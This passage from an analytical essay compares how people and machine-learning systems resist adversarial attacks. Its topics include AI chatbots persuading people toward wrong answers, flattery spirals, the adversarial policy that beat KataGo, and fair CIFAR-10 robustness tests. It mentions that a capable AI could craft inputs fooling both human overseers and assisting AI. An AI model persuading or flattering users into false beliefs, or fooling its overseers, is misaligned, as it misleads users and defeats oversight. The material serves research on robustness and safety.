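Reasoning can also lead people to the wrong answer, because a very persuasive argument can still be wrong. People in Liu and colleagues' quiz did far worse when Claude argued for wrong answers than when it argued for right ones. Explicit reasoning has nevertheless worked well far from the conditions in which people evolved, for example in mathematics and engineering, while classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from. This difference makes it less likely that human judgement fails whenever a problem is unfamiliar. But a problem that an opponent has selected because people get it wrong is harder than one that is only unfamiliar.

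The game of Go offers some evidence on how far deliberation protects against such an opponent. KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, which is roughly its form of deliberation. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo itself. It won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo searched far more than it needs to outplay people. The parallel is loose because human deliberation is much more flexible than a search through Go moves, but it suggests that extra thinking time can make an attack harder without ruling it out.

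Full disclosure halved persuasion, but that result may also overstate the protection, because the chatbot used the same instructions whether or not its listener had read the warning. A persuader that expected a warned listener might admit its aim at the start and concede a few points. All thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined had looked strong until an attacker adapted to them. Nobody seems to have tested warned people against a persuader that adapts to the warning.

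Consulting others helps only if they are less likely than not to be fooled. If an attack fools each person with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, it fools at least two out of three people with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

People with no time limit got 13.5 percent of the attacked cats and dogs wrong. At that rate, a majority vote of three viewers would be wrong only 5 percent of the time. But at the 60 percent success rate of the targeted animal attacks, the majority would choose the attacker's category about 65 percent of the time, so consulting others would make the attack slightly more reliable. Both calculations assume that viewers make mistakes independently, which real people don't, because they share a visual system and often share beliefs. Combining several classifiers has the same problem, because attacks transfer between them.

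Consultation works better when it brings in evidence the attacker doesn't control. Another player shown the same rewards would also have preferred the target square, but seeing the rewards the player had missed would have exposed the trick. Calling a supplier on a known number works for the same reason. Asking an AI system for a second opinion is safer than asking a colleague only if the attack doesn't also fool the AI. FAR.AI's researchers expect that a capable system could find inputs that fool both a human overseer and the AI assisting them.

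Time is another constraint. People may reason their way back to the truth if they have enough time and honest people to talk to, but they often have to act before then. The political effects mostly faded within months, whether because people reconsidered or because they forgot, but that would not have undone a vote or bank transfer made in the meantime.

### What could keep a hold on someone

An attack that works once may have no lasting effect. Flashing lights can trigger a seizure, but they give the victim no reason to seek them out again or show them to others. An influence can last without an attacker's continued effort only if the person's own reactions bring them back when they drift away from it. The belief that all critics are enemies works this way, because criticism then seems to confirm it. An attack of this kind would probably seem more like an intense form of ordinary loyalty,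 fear or vanity than like a strange picture.

The political conversations don't seem to have had this property, since nearly all of their effect disappeared. An attacker could repeat them instead. If each conversation shifts opinion by E and a share ρ of the accumulated shift survives until the next, the shift after many conversations approaches

$$E + \rho E + \rho^2 E + \dots = \frac{E}{1-\rho}.$$

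In the first 2025 experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If every conversation worked equally well and its effect kept fading at that rate, the combined effect of monthly conversations would level off at about 1.6 to 1.7 times the effect of one. No experiment in the table tested either assumption. If people began to seek out the conversations, the attacker could hold them more often and the limit would be higher.

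Flattery is a better candidate for influence that sustains itself. A chatbot's approval of one mistaken message can encourage the user to send another, as in the simulated conversations where users spiralled into false beliefs. This can happen without anyone intending it or searching for it. The loop is also easier to interrupt than an adversarial attack, because changing the chatbot or the user's habits may break it, and no opponent is trying to restart it.

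### Knowledge and behaviour under test

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics and child psychology. Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is what it does in a particular test. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when researchers show them an object floating without support, they stare at it longer, as if surprised. The babies' poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew.

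Firestone proposes three ways to keep such obstacles out of comparisons between people and machines. Researchers can give the machine human limits, such as a blurred view, or give people the machine's limits, such as a fixed list of labels. They can also adapt the task to each side. In his example of this third approach, people could recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapsed once the patch shrank below a critical size. Networks showed no such collapse on patches that researchers had picked using people. When another team picked patches using the networks' own responses, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

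Later work has weakened Firestone's other two main examples, which are the retina model that Elsayed and colleagues put in front of their networks and his own experiments in which people chose among a machine's labels. Researchers could also explain away any failure as an unfair test. Firestone answers that some differences survive fair testing. Nine networks could barely judge whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and neither eyesight nor the choice of labels explains the difference.

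A scientist who wants to know whether people and networks see alike cares most about competence, or what people are able to do. An attacker only needs people to perform badly, even if they are capable of doing better. Phishing training improved people's knowledge far more than their behaviour, but knowledge doesn't keep an attacker out unless people act on it. A fair test of security should therefore keep the distractions and time pressure of real work, while a fair test of perception should remove them.

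For adversarial attacks, a fair comparison has to match several conditions:

- **Access.** If the attacker reaches people through a stand-in, the attacker should reach the machine through one too, and the two stand-ins should resemble their targets about equally well.
- **Answer options.** Both sides should choose from the same list, and both should be able to answer "none of these" if either can.
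- **Viewing time.** A glimpse followed by a mask suits a network that processes a picture in a single pass. People who can look for longer should face a machine that can also examine the picture repeatedly.
- **Forewarning.** A robust classifier has practised on millions of attacks, so unwarned people are a poor match for it. A multimodal model can receive the same written warning as people do.
- **Separate optimisation.** Each side should face the worst inputs that the attacker can find for it, within the same budget.

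Optimising attacks separately for people and algorithms conflicts with the advice in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* to give both exactly the same trials. Identical trials make sense for ordinary pictures, but with adversarial ones they favour whichever side the attacker did not search against, just as patches picked using people gave a false impression of networks. The paper also recommends recruiting enough participants who are new to the task. That advice holds for both kinds of picture, and the three researchers who labelled the CIFAR-10 pictures don't meet it.

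### One change to the CIFAR-10 comparison

Bartoldson and colleagues' scores, about 90 percent for people and about 74 percent for the network, show how much a single condition can matter. The attacker had full access to the network but could attack people only with images designed to fool the network. Suppose the attacker had to use a stand-in for the network as well, with everything else unchanged.

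Nobody has published that test for the record network, but Mądry and colleagues' older network gives a rough guide. Full access cost that network 37.3 points of accuracy. An attack computed on a robust copy cost it 23.1 points, or 62 percent as much, and one computed on a standard copy cost it 1.3 points, or about 3 percent as much. The record network scored about 93.7 percent on clean pictures and lost 20 points to the attack with full access. Applying the same proportions gives:

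| Attacker's access to the network | Network's accuracy | Human score, unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 73.7% (measured) | 90.5% |
| Through a robust copy | About 81% | 90.5% |
| Through a standard copy | About 93% | 90.5% |

People look more robust than the network if the network's stand-in is a robust copy, but slightly less robust if it is a standard copy. The fair choice depends on how closely the record network resembles human vision. The record network is probably a worse stand-in for people than a robust copy would be for the network. If it is also a better one than a standard copy would be, the fair figure for the network lies between 81 and 93 percent, a range that includes the human score.

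A stronger attack on people could also change the comparison. The raters missed about 950 of the attacked pictures, roughly 300 of which they would have missed without any attack. To bring their score down to the network's 73.7 percent, a better stand-in would have to cause about three and a half times as many additional mistakes. That is a large increase, but switching from a standard to a robust stand-in produced a larger one in the animal experiments.
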